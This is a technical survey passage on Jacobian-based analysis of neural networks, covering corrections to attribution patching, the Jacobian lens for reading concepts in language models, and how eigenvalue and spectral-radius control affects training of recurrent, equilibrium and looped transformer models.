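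Averaging over more prompts does not necessarily remove attribution patching's errors. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that many components' errors on a prompt have the same sign, and that a component's error tends to recur on other prompts for the same task. In a GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. One reason errors might not cancel is that the second-order term has the same sign for δ and −δ, so patches in opposite directions can shift the estimate in the same direction.

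Regular errors are easier to correct. On a single prompt, Zhang and colleagues measured a small sample of components exactly and shifted all the other estimates by the sample's median error. In Gemma 2 9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to test the largest estimates exactly. For average effects across many fact-recall prompts, adding each component's typical error from earlier prompts removed 75% to 79% of the error. The correction needs exact measurements from the same task, but no second derivatives.

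## Averaging Jacobians over many contexts: the Jacobian lens

Attribution patching measures its gradient on one prompt, but researchers sometimes want to know what a direction does in general. To complete the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", a language model first has to work out "spider", so a push towards "spider" in the middle layers would mainly raise the score of "8". If the prompt asked which animal spins webs, the same push would raise the score of "spider". A Jacobian from either prompt therefore mixes the model's general disposition to say "spider" with its use of the concept in that context. To isolate this disposition, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, average Jacobians over many unrelated texts. They call the result the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, and test it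 on Claude, the language models made by their company, Anthropic.

### From a derivative to a list of words

The J-lens has one matrix for each layer ℓ:

Jℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′)/∂h(ℓ, t).

Here h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, and h(final, t′) is the final state at the same token or a later one. The average covers all such pairs of tokens in 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each.

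1. Run the model on a text and store the residual stream at every layer and token.
2. Choose one coordinate of the final state, add up its values over all tokens, and differentiate the sum with respect to the stored states. Averaging the result over the starting tokens gives one row of the matrix for every layer.
3. Repeat for each coordinate, then average the matrices over all texts.
4. To read a state h, compute Jℓh and apply the model's own final normalisation and output matrix, which give a score for every token in the vocabulary.
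5. Sort the scores to get a ranked list of words.

Step 2 sums the effects on later tokens instead of averaging them. With texts of equal length, this only multiplies the matrix by a constant, which the normalisation in step 4 removes. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues differentiate the penultimate layer's state instead of the final layer's, because including the last layer sometimes made the readouts noisier.

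Replacing Jℓ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens, an older method that reads an intermediate state as if it were the final one. *J-Space* (2026) compares the Jacobian lens (J-lens) with the logit lens on Gemma 3 4B, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The J-lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26.

Multiplying the output matrix by Jℓ gives one direction in the residual stream for each token. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that, to first order, this direction is the steepest for raising the token's average score across contexts, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. But in any one context, a different direction may be steeper, and the lens direction may even lower the token's score.

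The readout applies the Jacobian to the whole state, where a first-order expansion would apply it to a deviation, and it omits the expansion's constant term. This matters little when comparing two states at the same layer, because the constant would shift both by the same vector, but it can change which words rank highest for a single state.

### Swapping one concept for another

To test whether the model uses these directions, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged a state's coordinates along two lens directions, such as those for "spider" and "ant". They left everything perpendicular to both directions unchanged. In the prompt about the animal that spins webs, this changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar two-step questions, the swap changed the model's top answer to the one implied by the new concept in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus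 4.5.

Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17%, which suggests that the model uses the intermediate concepts before it has computed the answer. If the "spider" direction already contained some of the answer "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

Gurnee and colleagues also derived a vector for each intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply the concept. They split each vector into a combination of up to 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part typically accounted for 10–15% of the vector's variance, but swapping it produced the intended answer in 61% of trials on 90 questions, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they held the concept's lens coordinates at their original values, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%, so most of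 the remainder's effect passed through the lens directions.

In a simpler test, the model had to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. Swapping lens directions put the new item among the model's top five outputs in 88% of trials. Swapping only the lens part of a concept's vector did so in 59%, and swapping a remainder of equal size in 5%. This result is less surprising, because the lens selects directions by their effect on the words a model produces. The two-step questions are better evidence, because the swap changes the answer to a word that neither direction names.

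If the model uses the same direction for many purposes, replacing the "France" direction with the "China" direction should change its answers about the capital, the language and the continent. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps produced the intended answer 76 times, and 101 times at double strength. Swaps failed more often when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. The successes show that the directions influence the model's answers, but not that the mean Jacobian accurately predicts the size of the effect, because responses to large changes can be very nonlinear.

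Gurnee and colleagues also compared the J-lens with the logit lens and the tuned lens, which trains a linear map at each layer to predict the model's output. On six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, the J-lens recovered the concepts most reliably. It beat the other two even when the researchers averaged its Jacobians over only 10 texts. It was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, but they do not consider this a defect, because the tuned lens often gives the eventual output instead of the intermediate concept.

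Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge several limits of the lens. It can identify only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and it lists words without showing how they relate. Some readouts make no sense, and in roughly the first third of the layers most are noise. They leave open whether those layers contain nothing the lens could detect or contain something it misses.

### What averaging does to a spectrum

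Averaging can hide a direction that the network preserves, up to sign, in every context. For example, if the Jacobian has rows (1, 0) and (0, g), where g is a gate that equals 1 in half of all contexts and −1 in the other half, then the second row of the average is (0, 0).

| | Eigenvalue in the first direction | Eigenvalue in the second direction |
|---|---|---|
| Contexts with g = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Contexts with g = −1 | 1 | −1 |
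| Mean Jacobian | 1 | 0 |

A deviation in the second direction keeps its full size in every context, but the mean Jacobian maps it to zero. The lens therefore misses anything the network stores in that direction. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example to prove that the directions selected by averaging may account for almost none or almost all of the variance in a network's activations.

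In this example, each eigenvalue of the mean is the mean of the separate eigenvalues, because the Jacobians share their eigenvectors. This does not hold in general. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 2) and (0, 0) and the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (2, 0) have only zero eigenvalues, but their mean, with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), has eigenvalues 1 and −1 and preserves the length of every deviation, however many times it is applied. The sum of the mean's eigenvalues is always the mean of the separate sums, because the eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries.

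Averaging also changes singular values. Ostrow and colleagues consider matrices that share the same singular vectors and the same set of singular values, with the values assigned to the vectors at random. If the values are 4, 2 and 1, the mean of many such matrices has three singular values close to 2.33. The effective rank rises from about 1.95 for each original matrix to about 3 for the mean. In the gate example, it instead falls from 2 to 1. The effective rank of a mean Jacobian can therefore overstate or understate how many directions each original Jacobian uses. The same problem affects the layer eigenvalues that Fernando and Guitchounts computed from mean Jacobians.

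To see whether this happens in practice, Ostrow and colleagues computed 768 Jacobians in each of four open language models, from the middle layer to the last, using texts that ranged from poems to Python code. Their plots show that the mean Jacobian's singular values and vectors can differ greatly from those of the individual Jacobians.

The order of averaging and multiplying also matters. Suppose two successive layers have the same gate g. Together they multiply the second direction by g², which is 1 in every context, so averaging their combined Jacobian correctly shows that the direction is preserved. Averaging each layer's Jacobian first and then multiplying the averages gives a factor of 0 instead. The J-lens avoids this error because it averages the Jacobian of the whole computation from the chosen layer to the output.

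Ostrow and colleagues express the lens's response to a direction v of length 1 as a product:

‖Jv‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v).

The factor a is the average size of the response. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1 and measure how consistent the response is across later tokens (ρ_τ) and across contexts (ρ_c). In the gate example, the second direction has a = 1 and ρ_c = 0. If the gate were −1 in only a quarter of contexts, ρ_c would be 0.5, and the lens would respond to this direction exactly as it would to one that is halved in every context. We therefore cannot tell from a direction's strength in the lens whether its effect is weak or inconsistent.

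They tested the theory on small transformers that predicted sequences generated by three hidden variables. The first variable's effect reversed in half of the contexts, the second's in an eighth, and the third's in none. The lens ranked the three in the predicted order. However, the theory predicts a consistency of 0 for an ideal predictor's response to the first variable, and the transformer's was much higher. A network may therefore re-encode a context-dependent variable in a more consistent form, so less of it cancels in the average.

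### Noisy early layers and attempts to fix them

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, explain the noise in early layers by treating the lens as an approximation to the best linear prediction of later states. The mean Jacobian equals the slope of that prediction if the states follow a Gaussian distribution. For other distributions, the two can differ greatly, as they did for the tanh unit whose state was always −1 or 1. In Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that the approximation errors grew with distance from the output.

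Ostrow and colleagues object that the states of language models are far from Gaussian, because a few activations are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The gap between the two slopes also doesn't mean that the average effect of a small push is wrong. The tuned lens predicts outputs better than the J-lens but is worse at finding intermediate concepts, so poor prediction alone does not explain the noise.

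A few positions in a text account for most of the total squared size of the Jacobians. Yan and colleagues report that averaging over only the 10–20% of positions with the largest Jacobians made the lens significantly better at finding intermediate concepts.

*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* changes the derivatives instead. Like Golden's detached Jacobian, it treats normalisation factors and activation gates as constants, but it still differentiates through attention. It also halves the gradient through each product of two quantities in the MLP. For example, if the output is x × x and x = 3, the true derivative is 6. Multiplying this by x gives 18, twice the actual output of 9, and halving the gradient corrects this. These changes suit a lens that multiplies a matrix by the whole state and has no constant term, which may be partly why they help. However, the resulting matrix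 is no longer an average derivative, so its directions are not necessarily the steepest ones for steering.

In all but the smallest models tested, the R-lens ranked the intermediate concept among its top ten words more often than the J-lens did. The gain was largest in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens first showed it at layer 14. In nearly all the models, removing R-lens directions also reduced accuracy on 30 two-step questions more than removing J-lens directions did. At least some of the noise in early layers therefore comes from the J-lens itself. But "Japan" at layer 2 may be only an association with "sushi", not a step in answering the question.

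Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, attribute some of the noise to particular positions in the texts. Their J++ lens groups the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which in practice mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. It also uses the R-lens's modified derivatives and filters out spurious words. In preliminary results, the J++ lens found intermediate concepts more reliably than either earlier lens.

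Clustering could in principle separate the two kinds of context in the gate example, since one cluster would have a Jacobian with +1 and the other a Jacobian with −1. But the J++ lens combines the clusters' Jacobians into one matrix per layer, and with equal weights the two entries would cancel to zero again. Keeping only one cluster would make the direction visible, but with the wrong sign for half of the contexts.

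### Independent reproductions

Tests on small models give conflicting results on whether the J-lens improves on the logit lens. *The Jacobian lens*, an online guide, fits a J-lens to Qwen3.5-0.8B and finds that it recovers the target concepts better than the logit lens on all six sets of prompts. On misspelled words, it scores 0.781 against 0.432 for the logit lens. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. One of that study's measures was recovery of the next token. Gurnee and colleagues also found the J-lens worst at this, so part of the conflict may come from differences in what the tests measure.

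The most detailed reproduction, *JLence*, covers two Qwen2.5 models and two Gemma 2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. It checks the Jacobians against the effects of small perturbations and finds errors of 0.5% to 2.1%. For a question about the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower, the J-lens showed "Paris" in the middle layers of all four models, well before the logit lens did.

The swaps were less precise than in Claude. Exchanging "France" for "China" changed the answers about France as intended, but in Gemma 2 9B it also changed the answer for the capital of Germany to Beijing, with a probability of 0.72. In the smaller 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probability of Beijing for Germany was only about 0.005, so this side effect does not simply disappear as models get larger.

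*JLence* also failed to reproduce one of the main findings, that the lens directions affect some uses of a concept and not others. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Spanish" for "French" while Claude answered questions about a Spanish passage, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author who wrote in the passage's language, but still continued the passage in Spanish. In the smaller models, the swap also changed the language of the continuation. Removing 40 leading directions of the Jacobian from Gemma 2 9B reduced its multi-step reasoning score by 36%, but removing 40 random directions reduced it by 32%. *JLence* suggests that selective effects may appear only in much larger models. Its procedure also differed: it removed a fixed set of directions, whereas Gurnee and colleagues removed the lens directions most active at each token. However, *JLence* also found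 no selective effect when it tried a method similar to theirs on the Qwen models.

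## Setting the spectrum by design or training

Most of the spectra described so far come from networks that were already trained. Such measurements can show that a spectrum accompanies a behaviour, but not that the spectrum causes it. Researchers can also set the spectrum themselves, through the starting weights, the architecture or the training loss, and see how performance changes. This is better evidence of cause, although almost every way of changing the spectrum also changes something else.

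### Vanishing and exploding gradients

The original reason to control the spectrum was that training a recurrent network uses the same Jacobians as running it. Suppose that the loss depends on the state after n steps, and let gₖ be its gradient with respect to the state at step k. By the chain rule,

g₀ᵀ = gₙᵀJₙ₋₁ … J₁J₀.

If the Jacobian at each step shrinks the gradient by 10%, about 0.003% of the gradient remains after 100 steps, so the network can hardly learn from early inputs. With 10% growth per step, the gradient becomes about 14,000 times larger, and a single update can ruin the weights.

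In 1994, Bengio, Simard and Frasconi showed that a network that stores a bit reliably has vanishing gradients, because it keeps its state near an attractor, where the Jacobians shrink deviations. For example, the unit h′ = tanh(1.5h) can hold its state at 0.859 indefinitely, but its slope there is 0.394, so the gradient shrinks by a factor of more than 100 million over 20 steps. The gradient then carries almost no information about how an earlier input set the bit.

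In 2013, Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio gave conditions for gradients to vanish or explode in recurrent networks. In a tanh network with recurrent weights W, each Jacobian is W with its rows multiplied by slopes between 0 and 1. Gradients must therefore vanish if the largest singular value of W is below 1, and they can explode only if it is above 1. A value above 1 does not guarantee an explosion, because saturated units have small slopes. Pascanu and colleagues also proposed scaling down any gradient whose norm exceeds a threshold, which prevents damage from explosions but cannot restore vanished gradients.

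### Starting with singular values near 1

A deep feedforward network has the same problem across layers. If the random starting weights are scaled so that the mean squared singular value of the whole network's Jacobian is 1, the average gradient neither vanishes nor explodes, but the individual singular values can still differ enormously. In a wide linear network with 100 layers of independent Gaussian weights scaled this way, the largest singular value is about 16.5 and more than half are below a billionth, so gradients vanish in all but a few directions.

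In 2017, Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli studied how to keep all the singular values near 1, a property called dynamical isometry. They found that tanh-like networks can have it if their weight matrices start out orthogonal, but that ReLU networks cannot. Networks with dynamical isometry learned orders of magnitude faster than those without it. Random and orthogonal weights can have the same mean squared singular value, so this is fairly direct evidence that the spread of singular values affects training speed. The method sets the singular values only at the start of training, because learning then changes the weights. It is now mainly of historical interest, as most deep networks use skip connections and normalisation to keep gradients usable.

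### What gates do to the eigenvalues

Recurrent networks with gates, such as the GRU and the LSTM, are easier to train than plain ones. Can, Krishnamurthy and Schwab (2020), in *Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs*, worked out how each gate shapes the Jacobian's eigenvalues. They write the GRU's update as

h′ = z ⊙ h + (1 − z) ⊙ tanh(y), with y = U(r ⊙ h) + input,

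where ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The update gate z sets how much of the old state each unit keeps, and the reset gate r sets how strongly the old state feeds into the proposed new one. Both gates take values between 0 and 1 and depend on the state and the input.

At a fixed point, h = tanh(y), so mixing the two in different proportions makes no difference. The update gate therefore cannot move the fixed points, and its own derivative drops out of the Jacobian there. If z has the same value for every unit, the Jacobian is

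J = zI + (1 − z)K,

where K is the Jacobian of tanh(y). Each eigenvalue κ of K becomes z + (1 − z)κ.

| Eigenvalue of K | z = 0 | z = 0.9 | z = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.85 | 0.985 |
| −1.5 | −1.5 | 0.75 | 0.975 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.02 | 1.002 |

As z approaches 1, all the eigenvalues move towards 1, so every mode becomes slow. With κ = 0.5, the time constant rises from 1.4 steps to about 200. The gate also stabilises the third mode, which overshoots without it, but it only slows the growth of the last mode.

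The reset gate determines whether modes like the last one exist. With no input and no biases, a GRU has a fixed point at zero, where K = rU. If U has independent Gaussian weights and its eigenvalues fill a disc of radius a, the fixed point becomes unstable when ra exceeds 1, whatever the value of z. Both gates equal 0.5 at the fixed point, so the threshold is a = 2. A bias that lowers r to 0.25 raises the threshold to 4.

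In the LSTM, Can and colleagues find that the forget gate gathers eigenvalues near 1, while all the gates influence the spectral radius, the largest eigenvalue magnitude. Their theory covers large networks with random weights and assumes that the network's state is statistically independent of those weights. Training breaks this assumption because it adjusts the weights to the states the network reaches. The theory therefore explains why a gated network can easily have long memory before training, but not which memories it learns. Gates also let a network vary what it keeps from moment to moment, so the success of GRUs and LSTMs can't be attributed to their eigenvalues alone.

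### Controlling the spectrum during training

Gradient flossing, which Rainer Engelken introduced in 2023, adjusts a recurrent network's Lyapunov exponents directly. It computes several of them by the QR method described earlier, adds their squares to the loss, and differentiates through the calculation, which pushes the exponents towards zero. With an exponent of −0.1, a gradient shrinks to 0.005% of its size over 100 steps, compared with 37% for an exponent of −0.01.

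Bringing the exponents closer together also lets the gradient carry information in more directions. If two exponents differ by 0.1, one direction is about 22,000 times stronger than the other after 100 steps. Engelken found that flossing before training made networks learn tasks with long delays faster and more often, and that repeating it during training extended the delays they could handle. Since flossing leaves the architecture unchanged, this is good evidence that the exponents affect learning. But exponents near zero don't suit every trained network, since one that stores a bit in an attractor needs negative exponents.

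Making the recurrent weights orthogonal keeps their eigenvalues at magnitude 1, but it also rules out non-normal amplification. In 2019, Kerg and colleagues relaxed this restriction in the nnRNN, whose weight matrix is built from a Schur form. They kept the eigenvalues near magnitude 1 and trained the feedforward part. The nnRNN kept most of the stability of orthogonal networks and did better on tasks that require continuous processing of input, such as predicting the next character of a text. This suggests that eigenvalue magnitudes alone do not determine performance. But the feedforward part adds trainable weights as well as non-normality, so the gain may not come entirely from non-normal amplification.

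### Networks defined by their fixed points

A deep equilibrium model, which Bai, Kolter and Koltun introduced in 2019, uses a fixed point as its output. Instead of running a set number of layers, it solves h* = F(h*, x) for the input x. Differentiating both sides gives the effect of a small change in the input,

dh*/dx = (I − J)⁻¹Jᵢₙ,

where J and Jᵢₙ are the state and input Jacobians at h*. A mode with eigenvalue λ contributes a factor of 1/(1 − λ), which is 2 for λ = 0.5 and 100 for λ = 0.99. Eigenvalues close to 1 therefore make the output very sensitive and the equations hard to solve.

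In 2021, the same researchers added a penalty on the sum of the squared entries of J. To estimate this sum without computing the whole matrix, they multiplied J by a random vector ε whose entries have mean 0 and variance 1, and calculated ‖εᵀJ‖², which equals the sum on average. The penalty made convergence more reliable, and they reported an equilibrium model about as fast and accurate as ResNet-101, a conventional image classifier.

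Constraining the weights can also guarantee a fixed point. For h = ReLU(Wh + Ux), Winston and Kolter showed in 2020 that there is exactly one fixed point if the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of W is below 1. Repeating the update may still fail to reach it. For example, the rule h′ = max(0, 1 − 3h) has its only fixed point at 0.25, where the slope is −3, and a state that starts at 0 alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Moving the state only a quarter of the way to its updated value changes the slope to 0.75 + 0.25 × (−3) = 0, and a state that starts at 0 reaches 0.25 in one step. The eigenvalue therefore depends on how the state is updated, and changing the step size can make the same fixed point stable.

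### Looped language models and the carry

A looped language model can do more computation without more parameters by running more loops, but this helps only if its state stays useful. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) explains why such a model should receive its input again on every loop. If the input only sets the starting state and the Jacobian at the fixed point has a spectral radius below 1, nearby starting states converge to that point and the model loses the information that distinguished them. Supplying the input on every loop makes the fixed point depend on the input.

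Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, write the update of such a model as

h′ = Ah + Be + R(h, e),

where e is the encoded input and R contains the nonlinear part of the transformer layers. (This R is a function, not the residual Jacobian of earlier sections.) The matrix A, which Buehlmaier calls the carry, sets how much of the old state passes directly to the next loop. Prairie and colleagues drop R and require the remaining linear system to be stable, which means that A must have a spectral radius below 1. Simply adding the input to the state gives A = I, exactly on the boundary. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, join the input and the state and multiply them by a learned matrix, which leaves A unconstrained.

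Parcae makes the matrix A diagonal, with entries of the form exp(−Δeˢ), where Δ is a positive step size and s is a learned number. Every entry is between 0 and 1 for any s. Across five learning rates from 0.0002 to 0.001, the unconstrained model converged only at the lowest. Normalising the residual stream made it converge at the two lowest, and Parcae converged at all five. In the runs that diverged, the unconstrained A developed a spectral radius of at least 1.

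Prairie and colleagues also added their changes one at a time to a looped model with 140 million parameters. The table gives the validation loss, where lower is better.

| Model | Loss with 1 loop | Loss with 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained A | diverged | diverged |
| Constrained A | 8.99 | 2.97 |
| + a separate number of loops for each training text | 3.38 | 2.98 |
| + normalised input | 3.28 | 2.95 |

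Constraining A was enough to make training converge, while the other changes mainly helped when the model ran fewer loops. This is stronger evidence that a large A causes divergence than the correlation in the diverging runs, where a large A could have been a symptom. But the constraint also makes A diagonal, so the carry can no longer mix coordinates. The comparison does not separate the effect of that change from the effect of changing the spectral radius.

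Blayney and colleagues ran a cleaner test by replacing A in a similar 140-million-parameter model with a single number ρ. They trained versions that differed only in ρ, from 0.25 to 1, using about 8 loops on average and at most 16. With ρ = 1, the residual stream kept growing and predictions got worse beyond the trained range. The attention patterns also drifted, while those in the model with ρ = 0.25 repeated on every loop.

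The learned carry matrix A can remain stable without a constraint. Blayney and colleagues measured spectral radii of 0.45 to 0.52 for A in three conventional language models converted into looped ones. They also showed that standard random starting weights give A a spectral radius below 1 in wide models.

At 1.3 billion parameters, Parcae had a perplexity of 11.42, against 11.95 for an ordinary transformer of the same size trained on the same data (lower is better). Parcae used more computation because it ran its middle layers eight times. Stability made these extra loops usable, but the lower perplexity does not measure the effect of the spectrum itself.

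### What the carry leaves out

The Jacobian of the loop is A plus the derivative of R with respect to the state. Dropping R omits that derivative, so it is not a Taylor linearisation, and the spectral radius of A alone does not determine stability. In one dimension, a carry of 0.9 and a block slope of 0.3 add up to 1.2, so the loop is unstable even though the carry is below 1. The loop can also be stable with a carry above 1, since a carry of 1.1 and a slope of −0.3 add up to 0.8.

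What the constraint does guarantee is that the state stays bounded, provided that the block normalises its inputs. Buehlmaier proves this for a simplified version of Parcae, whatever its weights. Normalisation keeps the length of the block's output below some number B, so with a carry of at most ρ,

‖hₜ‖ ≤ ρᵗ‖h₀‖ + B(1 − ρᵗ)/(1 − ρ).

The state stays bounded and at least one fixed point exists, but the state may not converge to one. In a test with random weights and 32 coordinates per token, one or two of every ten models failed to settle within 20,000 loops.

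For the models that did settle, Buehlmaier computed the full Jacobian at the fixed point.

| Carry | Mean spectral radius | Models that settled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.841 | 9 of 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.896 | 9 of 10 |
| 0.7 | 0.947 | 8 of 10 |
| 0.9 | 0.974 | 8 of 10 |
| 0.95 | 0.988 | 8 of 10 |

Every fixed point was stable, but the spectral radius was well above the carry. The largest singular value was above 1 in every case, averaging 1.88 at a carry of 0.3, so a deviation could grow before it decayed. At a carry of 0.9, the gap between the spectral radius and 1 shrank by about a third each time the width doubled, up to 256 coordinates. Nobody has measured whether this continues at the widths of real language models.

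The carry also affects more than the eigenvalues. At a fixed point, h* = ρh* + f(h*), where f is what the block adds, so the length of the state is

‖h*‖ = ‖f(h*)‖/(1 − ρ).

Normalisation keeps the numerator almost constant, so raising ρ from 0.3 to 0.95 makes the state roughly 14 times longer. A normalised block is less sensitive to changes in a longer state, and in one model its largest singular value fell from 1.63 to 0.12. When performance changes with ρ, the cause could therefore be the eigenvalues, the size of the state or the sensitivity of the block. The carry also affects training, because it acts as a skip connection for gradients.

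Buehlmaier also proves that the eigenvalues of a transformer's Jacobian are those of its diagonal blocks, which connect each token to itself. This is because a token cannot affect the ones before it, so the Jacobian is block triangular when ordered by token. The blocks that connect different tokens affect the eigenvectors, singular values and transient growth, but not the eigenvalues at a given state. An eigenvalue plot therefore does not show how information moves between tokens.

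### Averaging the old state with the new one

Godin (2026), in *SCORE*, replaces a stack of layers with one shared block F and the update

h′ = (1 − Δt)h + ΔtF(h).

This is the GRU's formula with z = 1 − Δt, so an eigenvalue κ of F's Jacobian becomes 1 − Δt + Δtκ. Godin describes the update as contractive when F is Lipschitz-bounded, meaning that F can stretch the distance between two states by at most a factor L. The whole update can then stretch that distance by at most a factor 1 − Δt + ΔtL, which is below 1 only if L is below 1. Small steps slow a growing mode and can stabilise an overshooting one, but they do not make an expanding block contractive.

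On Shakespeare's works, a small language model with one shared block and 28 million parameters reached a validation loss of 5.41, against 5.67 for a conventional model with four separate layers and 34 million parameters. The two models differ in step size, weight sharing and parameter count at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them.

Other tests in the same paper separate the effects of some of these changes. On a dataset of about 1,000 molecules, the model that predicted solubility most accurately used averaging with separate layers. Its error was 0.533, compared with 0.542 when the layers shared weights, but this difference is much smaller than the variation between data splits. Averaging with separate layers also did slightly better than both the shared blocks and the original model in a five-minute language-modelling test. Averaging may therefore explain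 more of the benefit than looping does.

Godin also found nearly the same performance with Δt = 0.5 and Δt = 1/K, where K is the number of steps. With four steps, these choices keep 6% and 32% of the old state, respectively, in a direction that F ignores, so performance on these tasks does not seem to depend closely on that part of the spectrum.

### Penalising the loop's Jacobian

Ouro, the looped model whose state keeps drifting, gets worse at mathematics when it runs more loops than it did in training. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes the 1.4-billion-parameter version with STARS, a method that varies the number of loops during training and penalises an estimate of the Jacobian's spectral radius. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems.

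| Model | 2 loops | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Ouro | 64.5% | 67.4% | 55.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.3% | 70.5% | 53.0% |
| STARS | 66.9% | 74.2% | 65.6% |

Accuracy fell by 17.5 percentage points between four loops and eight after ordinary fine-tuning, but by only 8.6 after STARS. The penalty and the varied number of loops each slowed the decline when tested separately, and combining them generally worked best. The penalty therefore seems to help, but it accounts for only part of the improvement in the table. Accuracy still falls at eight loops, so training has not made the model settle on its best answer.

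Yang and colleagues argue that penalising the size of the whole Jacobian, as equilibrium models do, is too strict, because only the spectral radius determines stability. Their penalty instead uses an estimate of the spectral radius. They start with a random vector, multiply it by J once, rescale the result to length 1, and measure how much J stretches it. One round is too few for an accurate estimate when J is strongly non-normal. For example, the matrix with rows (0.9, 5) and (0, 0.8) has a spectral radius of 0.9, but starting from (0, 1) gives an estimate of 1.68. The penalty therefore also discourages transient growth. Because it acts at whatever state the model has reached rather than at a fixed point, it mainly brings neighbouring runs closer together.

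A network can be stable and still perform badly. In small models trained to add four-digit numbers, Yang and colleagues found that normalising the residual stream kept the state bounded, but the state settled where the model gave wrong answers. Normalising only the inputs to attention and the MLP preserved accuracy for longer, but the state grew with every loop. With STARS, an addition model kept 100% accuracy however many loops it ran, and its state converged to a fixed point.

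### Correct answers away from the fixed point

A model can also become more stable without storing its answer at the fixed point. Buehlmaier trained small looped models to copy a symbol across a gap of up to six positions. Each token could attend only to itself and the token before it, so the symbol took several loops to reach its destination. A model trained with eight loops was always correct at eight, but its accuracy fell to 89% at nine loops and 42% at ten, and was at chance from twelve onwards.

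For the two inputs Buehlmaier examined, training reduced the Jacobian's spectral radius at the fixed point from 0.84 to about 0.72. By that measure the model became more stable, but it gave the correct answer only while its state was still changing. After eight loops, the spectral radius at the current state was above 1. Linearising at the fixed point would have described the model's final state, but not the computation that produced the correct answer.

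The carry was also unnecessary for this task. Models learned the task with the carry fixed at 0.5, 0.02 or 0, and a trainable carry stayed near its starting value of 0.5. Setting the carry to 0 in a model trained with 0.5 reduced its accuracy on the longest gap from 100% to 14%. Since models trained without a carry could still store the symbol, accuracy fell because the other weights had adapted to the carry during training.

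When the number of loops varied between 7 and 16 during training, models with a carry of 0.5 still learned the task, though less reliably, while all six runs with a carry of 0 or 0.02 failed. Buehlmaier suggests that the carry makes training easier, as a skip connection does, but the failed runs do not show whether models with so little carry cannot do the task or are just hard to train.
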